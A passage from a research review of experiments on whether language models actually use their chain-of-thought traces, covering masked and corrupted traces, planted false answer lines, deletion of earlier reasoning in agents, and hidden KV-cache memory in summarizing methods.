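|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 54.0 |
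| Every copy of the correct answer | 73.3 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| All letters and every copy of the answer | 68.1 | 51.8 | 18.8 | 3.6 |
| All digits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hiding the prose raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, while hiding the digits reduced it to zero. AIME answers consist of digits, so the black squares covered the answer as well as all the intermediate results, which makes the second result less informative. Hiding only the answer is a better test, and GPT-OSS still solved 73.3% of the problems under that condition.

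In one printed example, the problem asks for the sum of all number bases that meet a certain condition. The trace lists two, 21 and 49, and gives the answer, 70, seven times. If all seven copies are removed, the trace still contains "21+49", so the model has only one addition left to do. The 73.3% therefore probably includes many problems in which the model did a small last step without writing it out.

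Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy depends on which numbers are in the trace and hardly at all on where they are. The table has an exception, in which shuffling the lines lowered GPT-OSS's score from 92.8% to 54.0% after the question and all the letters had been removed. A model can apparently identify the answer by the words around it, by checking it against the question or by its position. Removing one of these clues has little effect as long as the others remain.

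### The last line

GSM8K solutions often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia tested how much of a trace's apparent influence comes from that line. Garcia damaged the first, middle or last third of such solutions by swapping operators, adding one to numbers and exchanging words like "plus" and "minus". Damaging the last third reduced Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while damaging either of the other thirds did not reduce it. From these results alone, an experimenter would conclude that the model depends on the last steps.

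Garcia then removed the answer line, left all the working in place and repeated the test. Damage to the last third now reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a loss of 4 points compared with 76 before. The middle third became the most sensitive part, with a loss of 6.3 points. Most of the original loss came from damage to the answer line. If the damage turns "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25", a model that copies its answer will reply 25 however good the working is.

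Garcia paired correct and incorrect working with correct and incorrect answer lines to separate the effects of the two. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

| Working | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line clearly has the larger effect. Garcia puts the effect of the working at 1 to 5 points, but that figure applies only when the answer line is correct and the model doesn't need the working. When the line was wrong, correct working raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. Both models used the working to some extent, but a false last line often overrode it.

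Small models followed a wrong last line even when they had written the working themselves. Qwen 2.5-3B did so 69% of the time with its own working and 63% of the time with working that Garcia supplied. The same model also followed the wrong line 76% of the time on commonsense questions, where the answers were words rather than numbers.

### Larger models resist the wrong line

Garcia repeated the test, with correct working and a wrong last line, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some runs used a stronger version of the wrong line, which makes the results harder to compare.

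| Model | Wrong line | Correct answers | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Stronger | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Stronger | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Stronger | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | Stronger | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Standard | 41% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Standard | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Standard | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Standard | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Standard | 94% | 1% |

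Garcia describes a fall in how often models follow the planted line, from 100% at 7 billion parameters to 1% at 32 billion, but the two figures come from different versions of the line. With the standard version, the rate for the Qwen 2.5 models still fell steeply, from 59% to 6% to 1%. The 100% figure also counts an answer of −520 as following a planted 520, because the 7B model often added a minus sign. If only exact matches count, that model followed the line 30% of the time. It gave no correct answers under either count.

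Factors other than size also matter, since the three models with about 14 billion parameters ranged from 6% to 48%. Training on long reasoning traces did not help R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which followed the standard line far more often than the ordinary Qwen 2.5-7B did.

The 32B model did use the trace. Garcia looked separately at 70 problems that the model couldn't answer from the question alone, and it got 92.9% of them right despite the wrong last line. It could have done so without redoing the problems. In a solution like the one about the pens, the last calculation is still 75 ÷ 5 = 15, so a model can ignore a false "The answer is 17" and copy the 15 from the line above.

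### Which steps matter?

Many researchers damage one step of a complete trace at a time and treat the loss of accuracy as a measure of that step's importance. Garcia's results show that this method can simply locate where the trace states its answer. On GSM8K, damaging the last third of the trace lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy, while damaging the first third had almost no effect. To check, Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions set up named quantities early and never restate the answer at the end. On these, the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 3% after damage to the first third, but only to 70% after damage to the last third.

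Adding a correct answer line to the 60 solutions raised accuracy from 17% to 57%, and adding a wrong one reduced it to zero. Garcia recommends that researchers running such studies measure question-only accuracy, record where the traces state their answers, and damage every part of the trace.

Garcia overstates one comparison by presenting it as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' method that reverses their conclusion. Lanham and colleagues discarded the rest of the trace after a planted mistake or a cut, so no old answer line remained. The same is true of Yee and colleagues' altered solutions and of the long traces that von Recum and colleagues cut and damaged. Leftover answer lines are a problem for studies that alter a step inside an otherwise complete trace.

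### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied this copying in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu altered GSM8K traces that had led to correct answers, added the marker that precedes a GSM8K answer, and had the model fill in the number.

| Trace | Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, with a wrong number wherever the answer stood | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
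| Correct steps, cut off before the answer first appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Every number wrong except the answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Intact | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

Qwen and Llama answered almost perfectly when every number except the answer was wrong. (Gemma coped badly with the imposed format and scored only 60.4% even with its own intact traces.) Replacing the answer with a wrong number did more harm than removing it. Qwen solved about 40% of the problems when the trace stopped before the answer, but only 7.6% when a wrong number took the answer's place, and it usually repeated that number. Liu estimates that about three quarters of the problems Qwen solved from the shortened traces needed only one more operation on the last visible result.

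Whether the models answered with the last number depended heavily on the words around it. Liu left the correct answer in place and added a wrong number after it in four ways.

| Added text | Qwen copied it | Llama copied it |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is" and the number | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "Actually it should be" and the number | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note:" and the number | 20.6% | 33.9% |

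The position of the answer also mattered. Shuffling the steps of a trace lowered accuracy, but when Liu kept the step with the answer last and shuffled only the others, Qwen regained 99% of the lost accuracy and Llama 93%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, copied a wrong number 70.6% of the time, somewhat less often than Qwen and Llama.

Liu also offers weaker evidence. When the models wrote their own traces and answers without interference, the answer matched the last number in the trace 96–97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu argues that if the models weren't copying the last number, wrong answers would match other numbers in the trace more often. But a model that makes a mistake in its working will normally write the mistaken result last, so its answer would match the last number whether or not it copies.

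### Why some false answers do no harm

Garcia and Liu's results seem to conflict with another experiment by Chen and colleagues, who inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into GPT-OSS-120B's traces, up to three times for each time the trace gave the true answer. Accuracy was 91.3% both before and after. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model doesn't choose the most frequent candidate. They also conjecture that the equations in a trace jointly constrain the answer and suppress false answers. The differences between the experiments suggest simpler explanations.

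| Experiment | Model | Position of the false answer | Does a correct statement of the answer survive? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Qwen 2.5-1.5B | End | Yes | Copied 88–95% of the time |
| Liu | Qwen 2.5-7B | End | Yes | Copied 9.5% of the time |
| *The Last Word Often Wins* | Qwen 2.5-7B | End | Only in the working | Followed 59% of the time |
| *The Last Word Often Wins* | Qwen 2.5-7B | Above the question | Only in the working | Followed 2% of the time |
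| *The Last Word Often Wins* | Qwen 2.5-32B | End | Only in the working | Followed 1% of the time |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Not specified | Yes, often several times | No loss of accuracy |

Model size alone could explain the difference. If a 32-billion-parameter model already ignores nearly all false last lines, we would expect a 120-billion-parameter model to do the same.

Placement could also explain it. When Garcia moved the false answer from the end of the trace to a header above the question, the rate at which Qwen 2.5-7B followed it fell from 59% to 2%. In another test, models followed a false answer 5% of the time when it appeared near the beginning, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end. If most of the sentences about 123 were somewhere in the middle of the trace, even a small model might have ignored them. Chen and colleagues' results on shuffled traces, where a false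 sentence could land at the end, hint at this. Accuracy on those traces fell from 90.9% to 86.3% as they added more false sentences, though a drop of this size could partly be chance.

The surviving copies of the true answer probably helped too. Liu and Garcia each tested Qwen 2.5-7B on traces that ended with a false answer. The model copied the false answer 9.5% of the time when the correct answer still appeared just before it, and 59% of the time when the false answer had replaced the correct one. The two tests also differed in wording and format, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the surviving correct answer.

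The number 123 was also the same for every problem and unrelated to the working, whereas Garcia's false answers were plausible. These differences may help a large model dismiss 123, but they would have made little difference to Liu's smallest models, which copied a random number nearly as often as one that differed from the answer by 1. The prompt also matters. Garcia's stronger wording raised the rate for Qwen 2.5-7B from 59% to 100%.

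We can't tell which of these factors protected GPT-OSS-120B, because Chen and colleagues ran this test on only one model, always used the same false answer, and left the true answer in the trace. To find out whether the model can resist a false answer using the working alone, they would have to replace the true answer everywhere in the trace, including the last line.

### Answers that the trace never states

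Copying explains much less when the answer isn't a number. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave fixed traces to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, mostly for multiple-choice questions. The results below are from one pair of models, one that wrote the traces and one that read them, on 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
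| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 78.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Intact | 84.2% |

As on AIME, sentence order contributed very little. But when Wang and Wei deleted every sentence that declared an answer, accuracy stayed the same on MMLU-Pro and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and fell by about half a point on LogiQA's logic questions. They also cut the traces from the end, a little more each time, and accuracy declined gradually. It should have dropped sharply at the first cut if the models had been relying on a conclusion in the last lines.

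When the words that a trace shared with the correct option were replaced with words from a wrong option, the models did worse, but they chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the trace supplied more than relevant vocabulary.

Wang and Wei conclude that models use the words of a trace and short combinations of them. A phrase such as "rules out a bacterial infection" can favour one option wherever it appears in the trace. On a multiple-choice question, several such phrases may each be enough to identify the answer, so no single line has to contain it. Word order mattered more in competition math. In one pairing on hard problems from the MATH collection, accuracy was 76.7% with the intact trace, 28.3% with its words shuffled, and 7.3% with no trace.

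These results limit how far we can generalize from Garcia and Liu. Models will often use a ready-made number in the right place, but they can also draw a conclusion from text that doesn't state it. Liu's tests on logic puzzles also suggest this limit. The small models had no final number to copy in those tests, and shuffled traces kept only 7–46% of their advantage over guessing, compared with 68–87% of the benefit of an intact trace on GSM8K.

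### Deleting steps until the answer fails

If much of a trace is redundant, a small part of it should be enough to reach the answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues searched for such parts in math traces by five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They avoided two of the problems described above by keeping only questions that a model got wrong at least four times out of five without a trace, and by removing every step that gave away the answer.

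They then took the shortest opening portion of the trace that still led to the correct answer and deleted its steps one at a time. A deletion stood only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained plausible. They measured plausibility with a score based on perplexity, which is higher when a text surprises the model more:

$$\text{Attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{P(T) - P(\text{full trace})}{P(\text{answer alone}) - P(\text{full trace})}$$

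Here T is the shortened trace and P its perplexity given the question. The score is 1 if T has the same perplexity as the full trace and 0 if it has the same perplexity as an answer with no reasoning before it. Without this condition, the search could end with a fragment that reveals the answer but the model would never have written at that point.

On average, 18–31% of the steps were enough when the researchers used the model's internal signals to choose the order of deletion. Deleting steps in random order left 22–33%. The small difference suggests that many different sets of steps are enough. Deletion based on a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, left 31–43%, so a step that looks important to a reader is often unnecessary.

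The other 70–80% of the steps may still have contributed to the answer. A step is removable if the model can do without its content or replace it when reading the finished trace. If two lines of the pens trace both contain 84, an experimenter can delete either of them but not both, and the one deleted first will count as removable. The model may also compute small missing results internally, as GPT-OSS-120B probably did with 21 + 49.

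### Traces that stop too early

Some models appear to do worse with part of a trace than with none. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, tested four commercial models on AIME problems. They measured how many tokens each model normally used, then limited it to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that budget. With half its usual budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems, compared with 53% when they told it to answer without reasoning. With a tenth of its budget, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17%, compared with 67% without reasoning. Grok 4.1 was hardly affected, solving 83% with a tenth of its budget.

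Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning actively misleads some models. It might, since a half-finished trace can contain an intermediate result that looks like an answer. But they imposed a limit while the models were writing, rather than cutting a finished trace and then asking for the answer. They don't explain how they obtained an answer from a model that hit the limit. If the model stopped mid-calculation, it would score zero without having been misled. That would also explain why Gemini scored exactly 0% at two of the limits when it had to reason in comments.

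The comparison with no reasoning is also doubtful, because the models were only instructed not to reason. Ariel and colleagues showed that models often write out their working despite such instructions, and 67% is a very high score on AIME for a model that answers immediately.

In experiments that force an answer after a partial trace, accuracy mostly rises as the model receives more of the trace. Ballon and colleagues found this pattern in their tests. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B increasingly long openings of correct GSM8K solutions, and its accuracy rose from 2% with the question alone to 5% after one step, 27% after two, 53% after three and 77% after four. Partial traces may still mislead some models on some problems, but *Broken Chains* can't distinguish that from models running out of tokens.

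### Reading a trace and writing one

Chen and colleagues suggest that if models can read shuffled and incomplete traces, they might also be able to write the steps in parallel or leave some out. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this, and nothing in the readout experiments supports it. The model that wrote each line of a shuffled trace could see the lines that originally came before it. A reader can find 15 in "75 ÷ 5 = 15" wherever that line is, but the model needed the 75 before it could write the line.

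Garcia's results show how differently a model can use reasoning steps when writing a solution and when reading a finished one. While Qwen 2.5-3B was writing its own GSM8K solutions, Garcia interrupted it after each step and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after the first step, 14% after the second and 27% after the third, compared with 56% when it could finish. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step. It evidently needed to write most of its steps to get an answer. But when given a finished solution with a false last line, it usually ignored the steps and copied that line.

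A model that copies its answer at the readout is using the trace as memory, but it may be using only one result, and only after the calculation is finished. The line 14 × 6 = 84 can be useless once the trace contains the final 15, even if it was essential for computing 84 − 9.

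## Deleting earlier reasoning while the model is still working

Deleting a model's earlier reasoning partway through a task tests whether the model needs that reasoning to solve the problem. If the model was using the deleted text as memory, it should then make more mistakes or write more text to work out the lost results again. Tests on finished traces can't show whether the model needed its earlier steps while working, because a finished trace usually contains the answer.

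### Fresh reasoning and old reasoning

In Mouseli and Moayedi's file task, an agent manages three log files and a report. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The opening message lists which of the four files are locked. The agent then issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, it receives a message that one file's lock has flipped. If beta.log starts locked and flips twice, it is locked again, but no message states this.

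The experimenters rebuilt the prompt for every turn, which let them keep all of the agent's earlier reasoning or delete everything it had written except its commands. They measured the error rate V, the share of attempts to move or delete a file that hit a locked one, and calculated two effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{generate}} = V(\text{no reasoning, none kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, none kept})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{retain}} = V(\text{reasoning, none kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, all kept})$$

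The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Fresh reasoning, old reasoning deleted | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Fresh reasoning, old reasoning kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

For Qwen3-8B in the shorter episodes, which had three flips, generating reasoning had an effect of 20.9 percentage points and retaining it had an effect of 0.5. The comparison is less certain for Qwen3.5-9B, where the effect of retention could be up to 44% of the effect of generation, compared with up to 7.6% for Qwen3-8B. In the longer episodes, which had seven flips, the benefit of retention grew to 2.8 points. Keeping only the agent's short replies, without the reasoning behind them, gave no such benefit.

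Keeping old reasoning probably matters so little here because the full record of events stays in the prompt, so the agent can always rederive a deleted conclusion. Old reasoning would probably matter much more if the early messages disappeared too, as they can when a long-running agent has to shorten its history, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Deletion also causes extra work that error rates don't measure. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when its old reasoning was deleted and about 3,600 when it was kept. In a separate test on 400 saved decisions, it hit a limit of 6,000 tokens 112 times when it could see only its commands, but 5 times when it could see all its earlier text. The agent apparently used its old reasoning as memory when it could, and this saved effort more than it prevented mistakes.

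Qwen3.5-9B also completed the whole task more often with its old reasoning (65% of episodes) than without it (53%), mainly because it locked the report at the end more often. Every prompt included that goal, so deleting the reasoning did not remove it. The old reasoning may have helped the agent stick to a plan, although Mouseli and Moayedi did not check what the reasoning contained about the report.

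Old reasoning helps an agent more when the agent does no new reasoning. On the 400 saved decisions, keeping the old reasoning reduced errors from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this reduction came from caution rather than skill. Qwen3.5-9B correctly moved a log file 24 times when it relied on old reasoning, compared with 67 times when it reasoned afresh without old reasoning.

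Deleting earlier reasoning can also make an agent reason less in later turns. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B saw its history as plain text instead of a chat. When that history contained only commands, 87% of the agent's turns had fewer than 20 characters of reasoning, compared with 13% when the history also included its earlier reasoning. Its error rate was also higher, at 17.7% rather than 7.6%, but this is poor evidence that the agent had been using the deleted reasoning as memory, because it was also imitating a history without reasoning.

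### When the notes are out of date

Old notes can mislead the agent once a lock has changed. To test whether fresh reasoning prevents this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 situations per model in which a note correctly recorded a log file as unlocked. They compared the agent's next command with and without a new message saying the file was now locked. The table shows how many times the agent moved the file.

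| Agent, with its notes in view | Note still correct | File now locked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, fresh reasoning | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fresh reasoning | 40 | 1 |

When Qwen3-8B did not reason, the new message barely changed its behavior. With fresh reasoning, the message had a much larger effect on both models, and they were also more likely to move the file when that was safe.

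Qwen3-8B still made 21 mistakes with fresh reasoning. In every one, the file's lock had flipped earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was now unlocked. It sometimes wrote that the lock had flipped "again". In a rerun, labelling each message with the command it followed cut these mistakes from 26 to 13. The model had been reasoning from the record of events, but apparently had trouble telling two similar events apart.

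### What the fresh reasoning contributes

Fresh reasoning might help just by giving the model more tokens to compute with, or by showing it the current state of the locks. To test these explanations, the experimenters took another 400 saved decisions for each model and varied the text right before the command. The error rates below are per attempt and are higher than in the normal runs because the situations are different.

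| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| As many dots as the model's reasoning had tokens | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Dots made almost no difference, so the content of the reasoning must matter. More surprisingly, the table of locks was much less effective than reasoning, even though it contains exactly the result that the agent would otherwise have to derive. With the table, Qwen3-8B issued 148 move commands instead of 79 and checked a file's lock 18 times instead of 155. It made 32 errors, compared with 21 when it had no extra text.

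Correct stored results are therefore not enough for these agents. Their reasoning also has to connect the state of the locks to a decision about what to do, and a table alone omits that step.

In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi swapped reasoning between histories. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, and had the model reason about each. With its own reasoning for each history, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the locked-file history with the reasoning written for the unlocked-file history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. The model acted on the swapped reasoning even though the correct value was still in the prompt.

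Changing "beta.log is locked" to "beta.log is unlocked" in finished reasoning, with the rest left unchanged, affected whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one edited trace, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed a file as unlocked but then included an instruction not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. The agents seem to act on the plan at the end of their reasoning, much as small models copy the last line of a finished solution.

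The title *Computation, Not Memory* is a little too strong, because the agent still uses its reasoning as short-term memory when it writes a plan and looks back at it within the same turn. But it could mostly do without the reasoning from earlier turns.

One exception is that swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had flipped once since the opening message. The model moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with swapped reasoning, compared with 4 with its own reasoning. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved such files regardless of the reasoning.

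### Other agents

Results from other tasks are mixed on whether keeping old reasoning helps agents. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it improved Qwen3 models by about 2–5% on a benchmark that requires calling software tools over several turns. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping it lowered the average result on three of four measures in open-ended conversations, such as persuading someone to donate to charity.

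Old text can do harm because models carry forward their own mistakes as well as errors inserted by experimenters. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) looked at math problems whose details arrived one message at a time. Models do much worse on these than on the same problems in a single message, and deleting the model's earlier replies recovered some of the loss. In one case, a detail the model had invented in an early reply led to a wrong answer several turns later.

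The value of old reasoning also depends on whether the agent has stored the results elsewhere. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested this by deleting an agent's reasoning at chosen moments.

| Test | Deleted reasoning | Score | Amount of new reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway through an office task | None | 0.872 | 1,817 |
| | All | 0.815 | 7,491 |
| Which reasoning matters | All | 0.675 | Not given |
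| | All but the latest | 0.872 | Not given |
| | Only the latest | 0.760 | Not given |
| After the agent saved its code to disk | None | 0.759 | 1,289 |
| | All | 0.759 | 3,222 |

When the agent lost its reasoning midway through the task, it wrote about four times as much and still scored lower, so rederiving the reasoning replaced only part of what it had lost. Deleting the reasoning once the code was on disk did not affect the score, although the agent still reasoned two and a half times as much. Keeping only the latest reasoning worked as well as keeping all of it. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) similarly found that some reasoning is useful only for the next turn, while some supports actions over several turns.

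### Written results as variables

The evidence for memory use is strongest when a model follows a fixed procedure. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on two tasks of this kind. One was long multiplication, with a trace that lists every digit and carry. In the other, the model gets a grid of numbers and has to find the largest sum along any path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The trace is a second grid, in which each cell S holds the best sum up to that point and W is the number in the original grid:

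$$S_{i,j} = \max(S_{i-1,j},\ S_{i,j-1}) + W_{i,j}$$

Each new cell depends on the results in the cells above it and to its left. With a reasoning trace, the model nearly always multiplied correctly, but without one it often got three-digit multiplications wrong and failed completely on longer numbers.

The researchers then trained the model on multiplication traces without words such as "digit" and "carry", which left little more than a list of intermediate results. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Hiding the words in finished competition traces did no harm either, but hiding the digits did. In another version, the researchers replaced all the digits of each result with a single special vector. This barely affected multiplication but lowered accuracy by 9% on one size of grid, where the numbers are larger. Accuracy evidently depends on keeping the intermediate results, though they don't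 have to be in ordinary text.

To find out whether the model uses these results, Zhu and colleagues changed one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. One trace multiplies 8,493 by 7. The first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the digit is 1 and the carry is 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what the procedure gives with a carry of 4. The model used the number in the trace even though it could have calculated 3 × 7 again from the question.

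The model didn't always follow the change, particularly in multiplication, most often because it took a shortcut. In 7,967 × 1,000, for example, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still wrote the correct product, probably by copying 7,967 from the question. In an ordinary recovery experiment, this would count as a silent recovery. The model could ignore its written steps here because multiplying by 1 requires no calculation.

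A last experiment measured how much the model can compute between one written result and the next. The researchers merged neighbouring cells of the second grid, so that the model had to make up to three comparisons and additions internally before writing anything. It still managed this for sums of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger ones fell almost to zero. If someone deletes an intermediate result, a model like this can recompute it internally only when the missing step is small.

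These findings conflict less with Mouseli and Moayedi's than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues trained one small model on traces that all followed the same procedure, with no step for checking or repeating a calculation. The model had learned to use each result and move on, so we would expect follow-through. The file agent wrote freely and had been trained to reason at length, so it could go back to the record when necessary.

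### Carrying over only the latest text

Reasoning models can do without most of a long trace even when they are solving hard problems. In Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Markovian Thinker*, the method Delethink deletes nearly all of the trace at regular intervals. The model writes up to a fixed limit, typically 8,000 tokens. The program then discards the trace except for its last m tokens, usually half the limit, and starts the model again with the question and that remainder:

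$$x_k = q \oplus y_{k-1}[\text{last } m \text{ tokens}]$$

Here q is the question, y is the text from the previous round, and x is the prompt for the next round. In practice, q also includes about the first hundred tokens of the trace, which may contain a plan. The model processes each new prompt from scratch, so its cache contains nothing from the deleted text.

Nobody had trained the tested models to work this way. The table compares Delethink with ordinary traces of up to 32,000 tokens in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

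| Model | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, Delethink | GPQA Diamond, ordinary | GPQA Diamond, Delethink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.2% | 37.6% | 33.7% | 34.6% |
| 7B | 53.1% | 64.8% | 49.5% | 50.1% |
| 14B | 68.9% | 72.6% | 59.1% | 57.5% |

The important result is that deletion did little harm. Qwen3-30B matched its ordinary accuracy, and on AIME it solved almost exactly the same problems with and without deletion. The smallest model gained about 9 points on AIME, but this doesn't mean that forgetting improves reasoning, because the model thought for up to 128,000 tokens, whereas ordinary traces stopped improving at around 40,000. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model with a short text in its context acts as if it had plenty of room left and is slower to stop.

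The models managed without the deleted text, possibly because they didn't need it again, worked it out again, or had copied its important results into the part that survived. The last is quite likely, since a few thousand tokens can hold many results. *Random Attention* (2026) points out that models restate the values they are still using as they reason, so an important value rarely appears in only one place. We can't determine from accuracy alone how much each of these contributed.

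The models still needed some memory, because accuracy fell when the program carried over too little text. About 4,000 tokens were enough for the distilled models, but Qwen3-30B needed about 8,000. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried crossword puzzles, where the model has to keep track of every word it has found. Deletion made almost no difference on 7 × 7 grids, but on 14 × 14 grids the share of correct words fell from 24.2% to 19.7%. The larger grids had too many words to fit in the carried text. The model could in principle have solved the lost ones again, since the clues were still in the prompt, but there were apparently too many to keep re-solving.

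### Summaries that hold more than their text

*MEMENTO* replaces old reasoning with summaries. Kontonis and colleagues trained models to divide their traces into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. The training data came from 228,000 existing traces, and a version of GPT-5 wrote the summaries. An average block had about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194. The models first learned the format with all the text visible, then practised with the finished blocks hidden.

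With the pens problem, the process would go like this:

1. The model writes a block that works out 14 × 6 = 84 and 84 − 9 = 75.
2. It writes a summary, such as "75 good pens left, to share among 5 people", while the block is still in view.
3. The program removes the block's vectors from the KV cache, which hides the block from all later steps. It keeps the vectors of the summary.
4. The model starts a new block with only the question and the summary in view.

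Accuracy fell somewhat with this method, but less in larger models. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-32B scored 72.6%, compared with 74.1% for a control model trained on the same traces without blocks or summaries. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 57.3% and 64.7%. Reinforcement learning raised the summarizing 8B model's score to 64.9%.

It would be natural to conclude that the summaries contain nearly everything the models need. But the program computed the vectors of each summary while the block was still visible, and those vectors can hold information that the words leave out. If q is the question, T₁ the first block and M₁ its summary, the cached vectors of the summary depend on all three:

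$$\text{cache}(M_1) = F(q, T_1, M_1)$$

Removing T₁ from the cache afterwards doesn't change the vectors already computed for later text. In the example, the vectors for "75 good pens left" could still reflect the 84, although the text no longer contains it.

Kontonis and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding a step. After the model finished a summary, the program discarded the whole cache and rebuilt it from the question and the summaries alone:

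$$\text{cache}'(M_1) = F(q, M_1)$$

The words of the summary stayed the same, and only the vectors changed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, even though the model could write up to 32,000 tokens, enough to redo some of the lost work. So the text that the method had supposedly deleted was still contributing to the answers.

It is clearer that accuracy dropped than by how much. The test covered 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each under normal conditions and 8 with the rebuilt cache. The model had also been trained only with summaries whose vectors were computed while the original block was visible, so the switch to rebuilt vectors might by itself have lowered accuracy somewhat. Training a second model with rebuilt caches from the start would show how much of the 15-point drop comes from lost information. Delethink also rebuilds everything from text and did much better, but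 it carries over thousands of tokens of the original reasoning instead of short summaries.

A separate experiment shows that the vectors contain information from hidden blocks. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode, unrelated to the summaries, into the second block of a trace. They then trained probes, which were small neural networks, to read the digits from the cached vectors of different summaries. Guessing would get each digit right 10% of the time.

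| Summary the probe reads | Could it draw on the block with the passcode? | Digits correct, Qwen3-8B | Digits correct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, it came earlier | About 10% | About 10% |
| Second | Yes, directly | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | Only through the second summary | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The third summary is the most informative because the program had removed the passcode before the model wrote that summary, so the digits can only have come through the vectors of the second summary. In a tiny model trained on artificial data, a faint signal was still present seven blocks later. Its strength stayed about the same as the model improved at its task, which suggests that the leak comes from how these models are built rather than from anything they learn.

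A probe can detect information in a model's hidden vectors but can't show that the model uses it, and a passcode is useless for solving a math problem. Rebuilding the cache lowers accuracy, which suggests that the model was using something that was lost, but doesn't identify what. Together, these results are good evidence that hidden vectors work as a memory alongside the text.

### How to tell whether text is really gone

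If a model recovers after an experimenter deletes a passage, the experimenter has to establish what information the model could still use. In Delethink and in the file task, the program rebuilds the prompt as text, so vectors computed before the deletion can't explain a recovery. Methods that only remove entries from the cache need more care, as *MEMENTO* shows, because the remaining vectors could explain it.

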